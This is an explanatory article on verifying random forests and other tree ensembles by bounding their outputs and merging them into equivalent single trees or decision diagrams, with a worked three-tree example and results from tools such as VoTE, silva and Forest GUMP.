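# Verifying random forests by converting them into single decision trees and bounding their outputs

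## What does it mean to verify a random forest, and why turn it into one tree?

A random forest is a machine-learning model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on its own random sample of the same data. Practitioners use forests and related models mainly on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, such as loan applications, patient records and sensor readings. To verify a forest is to prove a statement about all its outputs over a whole region of possible inputs, for instance that a predicted dose never exceeds a stated limit. A person can read one small tree and see what it can return, but can't do the same for several hundred trees whose outputs add up. One remedy, which builds on an idea from the 1990s, is to replace the forest with a single tree and do the proof on that tree.

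### Trees, forests and cells

A decision tree computes its output through a series of comparisons. Each internal node holds one feature (an input variable such as income) and one threshold. An input goes left if its value for that feature is at or below the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which stores the value the tree returns. Every comparison involves a single feature, so the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the feature axes, called its leaf box. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, write this box as a product of intervals, one for each feature. The leaf boxes do not overlap and together cover the input space, so a tree is equivalent to a list of boxes with one value each. Researchers have also studied trees that test several features at once, but standard libraries such as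 scikit-learn and CatBoost use single-feature tests, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) note in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*.

Single trees tend to overfit: they follow their training data so closely that they do worse on new data. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, proposed to train many versions of a predictor on bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the training set, and to average their outputs when the target is a number or take a plurality vote when it is a class. His random forests, which followed in 2001, also limit the trees to random subsets of the features, so that their errors coincide less often. For B trees the averaged forest is

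f(x) = (T1(x) + T2(x) + … + TB(x)) / B.

Many classification forests also average their trees' outputs. Each leaf stores the proportion of each class among the training samples that reached it. The forest averages these proportions over the trees and predicts the class with the largest average.

Gradient boosting, the other common way to combine trees, trains them one after another, with each new tree correcting errors that the earlier ones left. The trees are typically shallower than those of a forest, and there are more of them. Once trained, the two kinds of model differ little. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write both as f(x) = p(T1(x) + … + TB(x)), where p divides the sum by B for a forest, leaves it unchanged for boosted regression, and turns it into probabilities for a boosted classifier. Both are called tree ensembles, and much of what researchers have worked out for one kind also applies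 to the other.

Recent evidence on how tree ensembles compare with other models comes mostly from boosted trees. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared three families of models on 1,815 tabular datasets, using default settings and counting only the best model in each family. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the datasets, conventional neural networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, on 34.5%. Trees therefore no longer consistently beat neural networks on tables, although Zhao and colleagues still repeat the older view that they do. Boosted trees still had an advantage on data with skewed features and ran much faster than the conventional networks.

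Tree ensembles stay in production because they are fast. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lexsi Labs, measured 1.2 milliseconds per prediction for CatBoost on one processor core, against 151 to 1,275 milliseconds for four pretrained tabular models on a data-centre GPU. Three of the four were clearly more accurate than CatBoost, but a fraud check has to finish in about 2 milliseconds, so the team trained boosted trees to imitate the pretrained models and proposed deploying the trees. Neither the speed nor the accuracy comparison included random forests.

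A forest small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example from here on. It has two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 10, and it averages three trees:

- T1 returns 0 if x1 ≤ 4, and 6 otherwise.
- T2 returns 6 if x1 ≤ 6, and 0 otherwise.
- T3 returns 0 if x2 ≤ 5, and 3 otherwise.

The thresholds 4 and 6 cut the square of inputs into three vertical strips, and the threshold 5 on x2 cuts each strip into a lower and an upper part.

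| Strip | T1 | T2 | Forest output where x2 ≤ 5 | Forest output where x2 > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 < x1 ≤ 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| x1 > 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The forest's output is higher in the middle of the square than on the left or right, and at each horizontal position it is one unit higher in the upper half than in the lower half. The six pieces are the forest's cells. In general, cells are the boxes formed by cutting the input space at every threshold in the forest. No tree changes its output inside a cell, so the forest's output is constant there.

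A path combination consists of one leaf from every tree. The example has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them, but no input has both x1 ≤ 4 and x1 > 6, so the zero leaf of T1 never occurs with the zero leaf of T2. That makes two combinations infeasible, one for each leaf of T3. The remaining six each match one of the six cells. In a larger forest, one combination can span several cells, because a threshold deep in one branch has no effect on inputs that take another branch.

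### Proof over a region, and testing

Developers usually evaluate a forest by running it on a test set of samples not used in training and counting the errors. This gives an estimate of how the forest performs on similar data, but it doesn't guarantee anything about untested inputs. In the example, the ridge covers a fifth of the square, so a few dozen random inputs would find it. Finding such a region quickly gets harder as the number of features grows. A cell that spans a tenth of the range in each of ten features fills one ten-billionth of the input space, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss it.

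Verification covers every input in a stated region. If it succeeds, it produces either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, a specific case that violates the property. The demand for such proofs comes from safety-critical engineering. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, use aircraft software as their standard of comparison. Tests and reviews make up more than half of its development cost, and since the 2010s the certification standard DO-178C has allowed formal proofs to replace some of them.

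A verification method is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if it can settle every case, given enough time. Urban and Miné require soundness of all formal methods. Tools often give up completeness, which leads to false alarms, where the tool reports a possible violation although the property holds. In the example forest, the outputs lie between 2 and 5. A method that took the lowest leaf of each tree separately would get 0 from all three, and could prove only that the output lies between 0 and 5. The method is sound, since these bounds are true, but incomplete, since it can never prove that the output stays at or above 2. It treats T1 and T2 as if both could output 0 for the same input.

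A random forest has finitely many cells, and one can in principle evaluate it on each. A sound and complete method therefore exists for properties of the kind described below, whereas Rice's theorem implies that no automatic method can be both sound and complete for computer programs in general. The method may still take too long to run. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list robustness verification among the problems that are NP-hard in general, so no algorithm is fast on every instance unless P = NP. They add that modern solvers can often handle large instances.

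A verifier also has to account for rounding. Computers store real numbers with limited precision, so adding up the trees' outputs before dividing by B can give a slightly different result from dividing each output first. A proof that assumes exact real numbers may therefore be slightly wrong about the deployed software. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani designed their verifier, VoTE, to use the same 32-bit numbers and order of operations as the libraries that had trained the models.

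### The range property and the robustness property

The range property requires the outputs to stay within stated limits. For a region R of inputs and two numbers α and β, it reads:

for every x in R, α ≤ f(x) ≤ β.

An output bound is an interval proved to contain the forest's output for every input in a given region. The example forest has the output bound [2, 5] over the whole square and the tighter bound [2, 3] over the region x1 ≤ 4. For a classifier that returns probabilities, the output always lies between 0 and 1.

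The robustness property requires that small changes to the input leave the output alone. With a margin ε > 0, it reads:

for every x in R, and every shift δ whose components all lie between −ε and ε, f(x + δ) = f(x).

With ε = 1 in the example, the input (2, 2) passes because every shifted input keeps both coordinates between 1 and 3 and so stays in the same cell. The input (3.5, 2) fails because raising x1 to 4.2 puts it on the ridge, where the output jumps from 2 to 4.

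When R is the entire input space, this is global robustness, and hardly any useful model has it. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that a classifier has to switch classes somewhere, and inputs on either side of the switch violate the property however small ε is. The same is true of any forest that returns more than one value, since its output changes only in jumps. Most checks are therefore local, with R reduced to a single input and the proof repeated for each input of interest. The alternative is to weaken the global property. Zhao and colleagues use a definition from Athavale and colleagues that considers only inputs the model classifies with confidence above a threshold. Their fairness property has nearly the same form: changing a sensitive attribute such as race must not change the class, even when the other attributes shift slightly.

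A random forest can classify most test samples correctly and still misclassify inputs very close to them. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained random forests to predict from six variables whether two moving vehicles would collide, and examined every input within a margin of 0.05 around each test sample, on features scaled to a range of length one or two. A forest of 25 trees with a depth of up to 20 classified 94.5% of the test samples correctly, but only 29.6% of the samples were robust, meaning that the forest made no misclassifications anywhere in the surrounding region. With the depth limited to 10, accuracy fell to 90.0% and the share of robust samples rose to 50.3%. Samples close to a true class boundary ought to fail this test, but that cannot explain why deeper trees did so much worse on the same samples. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suspected overfitting, and training on noisy copies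 of the data did raise the share of robust samples.

They also warn that the two properties together are generally not enough to make a system safe. Safety engineers usually write richer requirements specific to each system.

### One tree in place of many

On a single tree these checks are simple, because each input reaches exactly one leaf. To check a range, one compares the limits with the values of the leaves whose boxes overlap the region. To check robustness around an input, one finds the leaves whose boxes overlap the margin and checks whether their values agree. If a leaf fails, any input in the overlap is a counterexample. The procedure is sound and complete, and the work grows only with the number of leaves.

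A forest is harder to check because its output depends on the combination of leaves an input reaches across all the trees, and the leaf values alone do not determine which combinations are feasible. With B trees of depth d, there are up to 2^(d·B) path combinations. The boosted ensembles that Tanna and colleagues trained had up to 300 trees of depth 6, giving up to 2^1800 combinations. The great majority may be infeasible, but a verifier has to establish that.

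Verifying a single tree can be fast. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe work in which Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network to play the video game Pong, extracted a decision tree from it, and proved properties of the tree within seconds. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani doubted that single trees would be good enough for harder tasks, because they tend to overfit, and verified ensembles directly. Their doubt applies to a tree trained from scratch on the data. A tree that reproduces the forest cell by cell keeps the forest's accuracy, and its drawback is its size instead. Building it still requires finding out which leaves can occur together, but this only has to be done once, and every later property can use the result.

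The idea of replacing an ensemble with one tree is older than random forests. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, trace it to *Born Again Trees*, a 1996 report by Leo Breiman and Nong Shang. They reuse the name for the stricter task of building the smallest single tree that behaves exactly as the ensemble does. Both works aimed to produce models that people can read. The link to verification is more recent. Vidal and Ferry now treat proving robustness and compressing models without changing their behaviour as parts of one field.

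A bound proved for a single tree also holds for the forest if the tree is equivalent, meaning that it gives the same output as the forest on every possible input. For the example forest, one equivalent tree tests x1 ≤ 4 at the root and x1 ≤ 6 on the right branch, then x2 ≤ 5 at the end of each of the three resulting paths. It has six leaves, one for each cell.

To distill a forest into a tree, one labels a set of inputs with the forest's outputs and fits a single tree to them. The distilled tree can be far smaller, but it isn't guaranteed to agree with the forest on other inputs. Suppose no training inputs fell in the middle strip of the example. The fitted tree would need only the test x2 ≤ 5 and would return 2 or 3. It would match the forest on 80% of the square. A verifier could correctly prove that the tree never returns more than 3, but the forest returns 4 or 5 everywhere in the strip.

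## How are the outputs of a tree and of a forest bounded?

A single tree's exact output bounds over a region R are the smallest and largest values among the leaves whose boxes overlap R. For a forest, a pass over the leaves of every tree gives valid bounds, but they are often too wide because one input cannot always reach a given combination of leaves from different trees.

### A single tree

To find the leaf boxes, one starts at the root with the whole input space and narrows one interval at each test. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) writes each interval as (l, r], which excludes l and includes r, because an input exactly at a threshold goes left. For a test x_t ≤ η, the left branch lowers the upper end of feature t's interval to η if it was higher, and the right branch raises the lower end to η if it was lower. The other intervals stay the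 same. Computing all the leaf boxes takes time proportional to n·d for a tree with n nodes and d features.

The same boxes settle robustness. For an input x and a leaf box, one measures along each feature how far x lies outside the box, counting 0 if it lies inside. The largest of these distances is the margin that x needs in order to reach the leaf when all features may shift at once. The smallest such margin, taken over the leaves with a different value, is the distance to the nearest change of output:

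r* = min over leaves i with v_i ≠ f(x) of ( max over features t of the distance from x_t to box i ).

The six-leaf tree equivalent to the example forest returns 2 for the input (3.5, 2). The lower middle leaf returns 4, and x1 has to rise by 0.5 to reach it. The upper leaves that return 3 or 5 all require x2 to rise by 3. The lower right leaf also returns 2, so it doesn't affect r*, which is 0.5. A shift of exactly 0.5 puts x1 at 4, which still goes left, but any larger margin contains an input with a different output.

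Chen and colleagues reduce the running time from n·d to n by measuring distances while descending the tree. Each test changes the interval of only one feature, so the algorithm keeps the largest distance found so far and updates it using only that feature. At every leaf with a different label, it compares this distance with the smallest margin found so far. That margin has to start at infinity, but the printed pseudocode starts it at 0, which would make the answer 0 for every input.

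### Interval addition

The quickest useful bound for a forest treats its trees separately. For tree number b, let m_b and M_b be the smallest and largest values among the leaves whose boxes overlap R. Then for every x in R:

(m_1 + … + m_B) / B ≤ f(x) ≤ (M_1 + … + M_B) / B.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove this as follows. Any input in R reaches some leaf of tree b, so the tree's output lies between m_b and M_b. Adding these inequalities over all the trees bounds the sum. The final step p, which for a forest is division by B, must preserve the order of these bounds. The proof therefore requires p to be monotone, meaning that raising any of its inputs never lowers any of its outputs. Division by a positive number is monotone.

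They also apply the result to softmax, which turns the summed scores of a boosted classifier into probabilities, and describe it as monotone, but it isn't monotone in the sense the proof requires. If two classes both score 0, each has a probability of 0.5, and raising the second score to 1 lowers the first probability to about 0.27. If both scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.5 when both scores are at their lowest and also when both are at their highest, so the method would wrongly give 0.5 as both the lower and the upper bound. A sound lower bound for one class uses its own lowest score and the highest scores of the others. The proof holds for random forests that average probabilities, which do not use softmax.

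In the example forest, interval addition gives a minimum sum of 0 and a maximum of 15 across the three trees, so the bounds on their average are [0, 5]. The true range is [2, 5]. The upper bound is exact because an input such as (5, 8) reaches the highest leaf of all three trees. The lower bound is too low because it combines the zero leaf of T1 (x1 ≤ 4) with the zero leaf of T2 (x1 > 6), an infeasible path combination. The smallest sum any input produces is 6, so the true minimum is 2.

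An end of the interval is exact only if a single input reaches the extreme leaf of every tree, a condition that is hard to meet in a large forest. A smaller input region makes it easier to meet because it rules out some leaves. For example, over x1 ≤ 4, T1 can return only 0 and T2 only 6, and interval addition gives the exact range [2, 3].

In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used an earlier version of the method that gave looser bounds. It took the smallest and largest leaf values in the whole forest as the bounds on the average, which gives [0, 6] in the example. Both versions visit each leaf once, so 25 trees of depth 20 require at most about 26 million visits, while the number of path combinations can reach 2^500.

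### Exact enumeration in VoTE

VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier, finds the exact range by going through the trees one at a time. It tracks a box of inputs, initially the whole region, and a running sum, initially zero. At each internal node it splits the box along the test and follows each side in turn. If a side is empty, no input takes that route, so VoTE skips every combination that would have continued from it. At a leaf it adds the leaf's value to the sum and moves to the root of the next tree. After the last tree it divides the sum by B and passes the box and its output to a property checker. If the property holds, VoTE continues with the remaining routes; otherwise it stops and returns the box as a counterexample.

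In the example, VoTE first takes the left branch of T1, which gives the box x1 ≤ 4 and a sum of 0. In T2, the side x1 > 6 does not overlap this box, so VoTE discards it before reaching T3, which eliminates both infeasible combinations at once. The other side of T2 leaves the box unchanged and raises the sum to 6. T3 then splits the box in two, with outputs 2 and 3. The right branch of T1 leads to the remaining four boxes, with outputs 4, 5, 2 and 3. The smallest and largest of the six outputs are 2 and 5.

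An equivalent tree would store these six boxes and their outputs in its leaves. VoTE checks each box and then discards it, which saves memory but requires a new walk for each property.

VoTE takes the smaller side of each cut first, while its predecessor VoRF always took the left side first. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani expected the new order to reveal empty boxes sooner. The new order made robustness checks on forests 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast in one experiment and 4.2 to 11.2 times as fast in another. The order cannot change how many combinations a complete walk visits, so much of the gain probably comes from inputs that fail the check, where the walk ends at the first counterexample. When VoTE checked ranges on boosted trees and every combination passed, the new order made it at most 1.2 times as fast.

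The first experiment used the collision task described earlier, with 30,000 training samples and 3,000 test samples from a simulator. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran the robustness checks on one desktop computer, and the times below cover all 3,000 test samples.

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | VoRF | VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 90.4% | 79 s | 56 s |
| 10 | 25 | 90.0% | 422 s | 286 s |
| 15 | 20 | 93.0% | 399 s | 273 s |
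| 15 | 25 | 92.9% | 2,351 s | 1,651 s |
| 20 | 20 | 94.2% | 930 s | 367 s |
| 20 | 25 | 94.5% | 5,499 s | 2,520 s |

The slowest VoTE run averaged 0.84 seconds per sample, which is practical, but adding five trees multiplied the time by five to seven. After Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added 750,000 noisy copies of the training samples, a forest with 25 trees of depth 20 took 53,387 seconds to check, or nearly 15 hours. They found that forests trained without the noise had fewer path combinations because many of their branches ended before the depth limit. At this size, the added noise raised the share of robust samples only from 29.6% to 32.7%.

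Their second experiment used MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The noise could change a pixel's brightness by one level on a 0–255 scale. Varying every pixel at once would have taken VoTE too long, so they varied only the pixels inside a 5 × 5 window and moved the window across the image. A forest with 25 trees of depth 20 classified 96.4% of the test images correctly, and 83.7% were robust to noise within these windows. In one image that was not robust, an invisible change to a single pixel changed the predicted digit. VoTE took 1,552 seconds for the whole test set, while VoRF took 17,360.

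The exact method scales poorly without the window. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tried to list all feasible combinations over the full space of images, VoTE finished with four trees of depth 10, but they stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours. Trees trained on 784 pixels seldom test the same pixel, so VoTE can discard few combinations as contradictory.

The range checks avoided this problem for forests. VoTE tries interval addition first and walks the trees only if the quick bound fails. In both experiments, the task was to prove that the class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and every forest passed within fractions of a second. This is easy to prove, since an average of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot leave that range. The experiments show that interval addition is fast, but they give little evidence of whether its bounds would be tight enough to prove a narrower limit, such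 as a maximum dose.

For boosted trees, the quick bounds were too wide, so VoTE had to use the exact walk. It took 8,750 seconds for 25 trees of depth 15 on the collision task and could not complete the check on the digits.

### Splitting only where the quick bound fails

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) combines the two methods. The extended VoTE applies interval addition to a region and compares the resulting interval with the property. For a range property, the check returns "pass" if the whole interval lies within the limits, "fail" if the whole interval lies outside them, and "unsure" otherwise. If the result is "unsure", VoTE picks a tree, splits the region along that tree's leaf boxes, and repeats the check on each part. That tree's output is now a known number on each part, so only the remaining trees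 can make the interval too wide. Once no trees remain, the output is a single value and the check always returns "pass" or "fail".

The proof that the example forest never returns less than 2 starts with the interval [0, 5] over the whole square, which is inconclusive. Splitting along T1 gives the intervals [2, 3] over x1 ≤ 4 and [2, 5] over x1 > 4. Neither interval goes below 2, so the proof needs two boxes, while the exact walk visits six. Disproving the false claim that the output never exceeds 4 takes more splitting. The region x1 > 4 must be split along T2, and then its middle strip along T3, to isolate the upper middle cell, where the output is 5.

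A robustness check works the same way, but with a set of possible classes instead of the interval. It passes if only the correct class is possible and fails if the correct class is impossible.

The speed-up was large for forests. On the collision task, the time for 25 trees of depth 15 fell from 1,637 seconds to 2. On the digits with the 5 × 5 window, the time for 50 trees of depth 5 fell from 21,041 seconds to 91. A forest with 75 trees of depth 10 took 141 seconds, whereas the exact walk had not finished after seven hours. Boosted trees on the digits ran only 1.1 to 3.8 times as fast as before.

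Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani could now drop the window and vary all 784 pixels at once. Checking the whole test set took 12 seconds for a forest with 25 trees of depth 10. Only 25.7% of the images were robust, compared with 74.8% under the window, so the earlier figure had greatly overstated robustness to noise across the image. With 50 trees the time rose to 7,636 seconds, and with 75 the run did not finish within the time limit. The time per image also varied widely. In one of the longer runs, a single image took 34% of the total, which makes it difficult to estimate the full running time from a few trial images.

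### Abstract interpretation in silva

Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, arrived at a similar procedure from program analysis. Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977, runs a program on simple descriptions of sets of values. The analysis is sound because each operation must return a description that covers every result the program could produce from those values, though the description may also include results the program could not produce.

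The tool silva represents sets of inputs as boxes. For a given box, it finds the leaves that each tree can reach and uses interval addition to bound the average score of every class. It then rules out any class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class. Suppose four classes have score intervals of [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4]. The third class always scores at least 5, so the second and fourth cannot win. The first and third remain possible.

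To check an input, silva compares the set of possible classes for a box with the class that the forest gives to the unchanged input. If that class is the only one in the set, the box needs no more work. If it is missing from the set, every input in the box is a counterexample. Otherwise, silva splits the box along the leaves of the next tree, starting with the boxes that seem most likely to contain a counterexample.

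Ranzato and Zanella prove that this procedure is sound and complete whenever the chosen shapes can represent every test in the trees exactly. Boxes can do this for tests on single features, because cutting a box at a threshold produces two boxes. A test on the sum or difference of two features can leave a sloping edge, so the analysis would need octagons instead.

They say that VoTE, by comparison, works only with boxes, lacks such a proof, and returns no counterexamples. The last claim is hard to reconcile with Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's description of VoTE, in which a failed check returns the box that caused the failure.

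Ranzato and Zanella compared the speed of the two tools on 10,000 MNIST test images. They let every pixel change by at most one brightness level, which allows up to 3^784 variants of each image. They allowed seven hours per forest. For the largest forest, they also limited silva to 60 seconds per image, which left some images undecided, so the result is a range.

| Trees | Depth | Robust, silva | Time, silva | Robust, VoTE | Time, VoTE |
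|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 4 s | 13.6% | 8 s |
| 25 | 10 | 24.2% | 20 s | 25.7% | 11 s |
| 50 | 5 | 17.8% | 576 s | 14.2% | 833 s |
| 50 | 10 | 30.2% | 4,353 s | 31.4% | 7,704 s |
| 75 | 5 | 19.4–20.2% | 8,289 s | – | over 7 hours |

silva was faster on four of the five forests, by a factor of less than two on the larger forests that both tools finished. The robustness figures are harder to interpret. Two sound and complete tools must agree exactly on the same forest, yet the shares differ by up to 3.6 percentage points. The two columns come from separately trained forests with the same settings, which may account for part of the gap, but Ranzato and Zanella could not explain it. According to NSC's *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2020), a project page at Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre, Törnblom led a comparison of silva and VoTE from November 2020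 to January 2021 to check that both tools were correct.

Ranzato and Zanella also used silva to compare forests of different shapes. With the same noise on every pixel and one second per image, silva took 29 seconds for 25 trees of depth 25, and 874 seconds for 50 trees of the same depth. The larger forest classified 96.5% of the images correctly, but its answer stayed the same under all permitted noise for only about 43%. On the collision task, this share had fallen steadily as the trees grew deeper. On the images, at a fixed number of trees, it tended to rise with depth up to 25 and fall slightly by 50, so shallow forests are not always more robust.

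The second dataset, Sensorless, has 48 features taken from electric drive signals and 11 classes. A forest with 35 trees of depth 15 classified 99.9% of the 10,000 test samples correctly. When every feature could shift by up to 1% of its range, only 23.9% of the samples kept their class. The check took 0.15 seconds per sample on average and 68 seconds at most.

Finding a counterexample can be much easier than proving that none exists, because one box containing a counterexample is enough. For example, silva found one for a forest with 100 trees of depth 100, which is larger than any forest that Ranzato and Zanella ran over a complete test set. The original image showed a 7. After changes to the image that were too small to see, the forest gave equal scores to 2 and 7.

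### Later versions

*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) formalized VoTE's combined method as a recursive algorithm. The algorithm takes a set of trees, a region and a property checker as inputs, so a user can supply a new property without changing the engine. The paper also extended VoTE to run its analysis on several processor cores and added an environment in which other tools can run the same tests.

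*Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) extends VoTE to images that rotate, shift or change size while the lighting also changes. A rotation moves all the pixels together, so the possible images don't form a box. The method therefore rotates the image in steps, records the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and widens this interval to allow for the lighting. If a pixel takes values from 1 to 6 and the lighting can add or subtract 1, its interval becomes 0 to 7. The intervals of all the pixels together form a box, which VoTE can check.

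Even forests trained on deliberately altered images could not handle these changes. Some of the failures may be false alarms, because the box lets each pixel vary independently and so includes many images that no rotation would produce. A pass is more informative because it covers every rotation step used to build the intervals, though images rotated by angles between those steps may fall outside the box.

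The Linköping group has since applied the same bounds to explaining individual predictions. Törnblom's poster *Formal Reasoning about Input-Output Relations of Tree Ensembles* gives the example of a model that refuses a loan, with "low education" and "missed payments" as a correct explanation that contains nothing superfluous. The explanation is correct if those two features alone determine the decision, which a verifier can test by fixing them and letting the others take any value. In the example forest, x1 = 5 is enough to explain why the output at (5, 2) is at least 4, because the forest then returns 4 or 5 for every x2. Linköping University lists Törnblom's 2025 doctoral thesis on tree ensembles and a 2026 journal article on finding minimum-cost explanations for their predictions.

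## How can a forest be merged into one tree that computes the same function?

A program can merge a forest by attaching a copy of the next tree to every leaf of the current one. Each input then follows a single path through all the trees, ending at a leaf that stores what the forest would have returned. The merged tree is equivalent to the forest but can be large, and most of the research is about keeping it small.

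### Merging leaf by leaf

Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen (2025), in *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, define the merge recursively. Like VoTE, their algorithm goes through the trees one at a time and keeps a running total, but it also copies each test into the new tree. After the last tree, it creates a leaf that stores the result. They treat forests that vote, so the total is a list of vote counts and the result is the class with the most votes. If the forest averages numbers instead, the result is the total divided by B.

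In the example forest, attaching T2 to both leaves of T1 gives four leaves with running totals of 6, 0, 12 and 6. Attaching T3 to each of these gives eight leaves, which store the averages 2, 3, 0, 1, 4, 5, 2 and 3. No input reaches the leaves with 0 and 1, because they belong to the two infeasible path combinations. The tree is equivalent to the forest, but taking the minimum and maximum over all its leaves gives [0, 5], the same loose interval as interval addition.

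To avoid such leaves, the program tracks the box of inputs that can reach the current node, again as VoTE does. If the whole box lies on one side of a test, the path has already decided that test, so the program omits it and follows only the possible branch. On the left side of T1, x1 is at most 4, so the test x1 ≤ 6 disappears and T2 always adds 6. This leaves six leaves:

| Leaf box | Total after T1 | Total after T2 | Total after T3 | Leaf value |
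|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 4, x2 ≤ 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| x1 ≤ 4, x2 > 5 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 < x1 ≤ 6, x2 ≤ 5 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 < x1 ≤ 6, x2 > 5 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| x1 > 6, x2 ≤ 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| x1 > 6, x2 > 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The smallest leaf value is 2 and the largest is 5. Some input reaches every leaf, so [2, 5] is the exact range.

Deleting a test also saves work, because it removes a whole branch and the copies of all later trees that the program would have attached to it. Without deletion, n trees with m leaves each produce a tree with m^n leaves.

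### Sharing equal subtrees

The left and right strips of the merged example end in the same subtree, which tests x2 ≤ 5 and returns 2 or 3. A decision diagram stores that subtree once, with both branches leading to it, so the example needs four tests and four end values instead of the tree's five tests and six leaves.

An algebraic decision diagram (ADD) is a decision diagram whose end nodes hold values a program can calculate with, such as numbers. Every path runs through the tests in the same order, and each test's branches lead to different nodes. A program adds two ADDs by walking through both together and adding their end values, which takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes.

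In 2021 Frederik Gossen and Bernhard Steffen published a method that uses this addition to merge forests. Murtovi's doctoral dissertation, *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (2025), describes it in detail. The method first turns each tree into an ADD whose end nodes each hold a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. It then adds the diagrams one by one, so the end nodes hold the forest's vote counts. Finally, it replaces each list with the class that has the most votes and merges any nodes that are now equal. Ties go to the lower-numbered class, and the merged model is equivalent to the forest only if both break ties the same way.

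ADD addition treats x1 ≤ 4 and x1 ≤ 6 as unrelated yes-or-no tests, so the sum includes paths that no input can take. Adding the three example trees this way gives six tests and six end values, including the unreachable 0 and 1. Gossen and Steffen remove these infeasible paths by traversing the diagram while tracking a box of possible inputs and skipping every test whose result the box already determines. This reduces the example to four tests and four end values. Doing this after every addition is often worthwhile, because later trees would otherwise extend the infeasible paths.

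Removing infeasible paths occasionally makes a diagram larger. Two paths may share a test whose result is already determined on one path but not on the other. The program then has to split the part they share. Murtovi gives an example in which the diagram grows by one node.

### Vote counts and winners

Storing only the winning class instead of the vote counts makes the diagram much smaller. Vote counts of 14–1–2 and 15–1–1 need separate end nodes, although the first class wins in both. Among 19 forests that Murtovi examined, the diagram with vote counts was up to 141 times as large as the one with only winners, and at least ten times as large for nine of the forests.

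The program has to keep the vote counts, not just the winners, until it has added all the trees. Suppose five trees vote 3–2 for class A and another five vote 5–0 for class B. Class B wins 7–3, but comparing only the winner of each group would give a draw. Because the intermediate diagrams hold these counts, they can be far larger than the final one.

It can still drop the counts wherever the outcome is already certain. If 17 of 25 trees have voted and the counts are 14, 1 and 2, the other eight trees cannot change the winner. This rule applies only after more than half of the trees have voted. A more precise check also accounts for which inputs are still possible. Suppose three trees vote for class B when x is below 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Once the first tree has voted for B, x must be below 3, so the other two will also vote for B and the program can stop after one tree. Murtovi found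 that this check made Gossen and Steffen's method 3.62 times as fast on average, compared with 2.18 times for the best rule based on counts alone.

An even faster statistical shortcut picks a class as the winner if, in the training data, that class always won after receiving the same number of votes at the same stage. This made the method 51.63 times as fast but lowered test accuracy by 0.8% on average. The resulting diagram can disagree with the forest, so a proof about the diagram may not hold for the forest.

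A model that stores only the winning class is enough to check robustness, but it doesn't record how close the vote was. Forests that average numbers can't use this shortcut, because each distinct average needs its own leaf. Murtovi notes that boosted trees, whose leaves store real-valued scores, seldom contain equal subtrees to share. Forests that average probabilities probably have the same problem. All the measurements below come from forests that vote.

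### Checking properties in Forest GUMP

*Forest GUMP* (Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues, 2023) presents a web tool that trains a forest on a user's data, merges it with Gossen and Steffen's method and displays the resulting diagram. In one example, which uses the Iris dataset of measurements of flowers from three species, a forest of three trees with 39 nodes became a vote-count diagram with 83 nodes. Removing infeasible paths reduced it to 43 nodes, and keeping only the winning class reduced it to 18. The paper also cites Gossen and Steffen's experience that the method can handle 10,000 trees if it removes infeasible paths, but already struggles with 100 if it doesn't.

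A forest of 20 trees with 284 nodes became a diagram with 310 nodes, in which a prediction takes at most 19 tests. Changing the random seed used in training produced diagrams with 138 to 519 nodes, and the larger ones did not necessarily predict better.

To verify a property, the user states a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which lists the allowed classes. The tool removes infeasible paths as before, but starts from the precondition's box instead of the whole input space. This leaves only the paths that inputs in the box can take. If they all end in allowed classes, the property holds. Otherwise, any path to a forbidden class gives a counterexample. In the Iris example, the tool proved that the forest never predicts the species virginica for flowers with a petal length below 5.3 and a petal width below 1.67. In the running example, the precondition x1 ≤ 4 leaves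 only the end values 2 and 3. The tool can check local robustness the same way, with a small box around one input as the precondition and that input's current class as the only allowed one.

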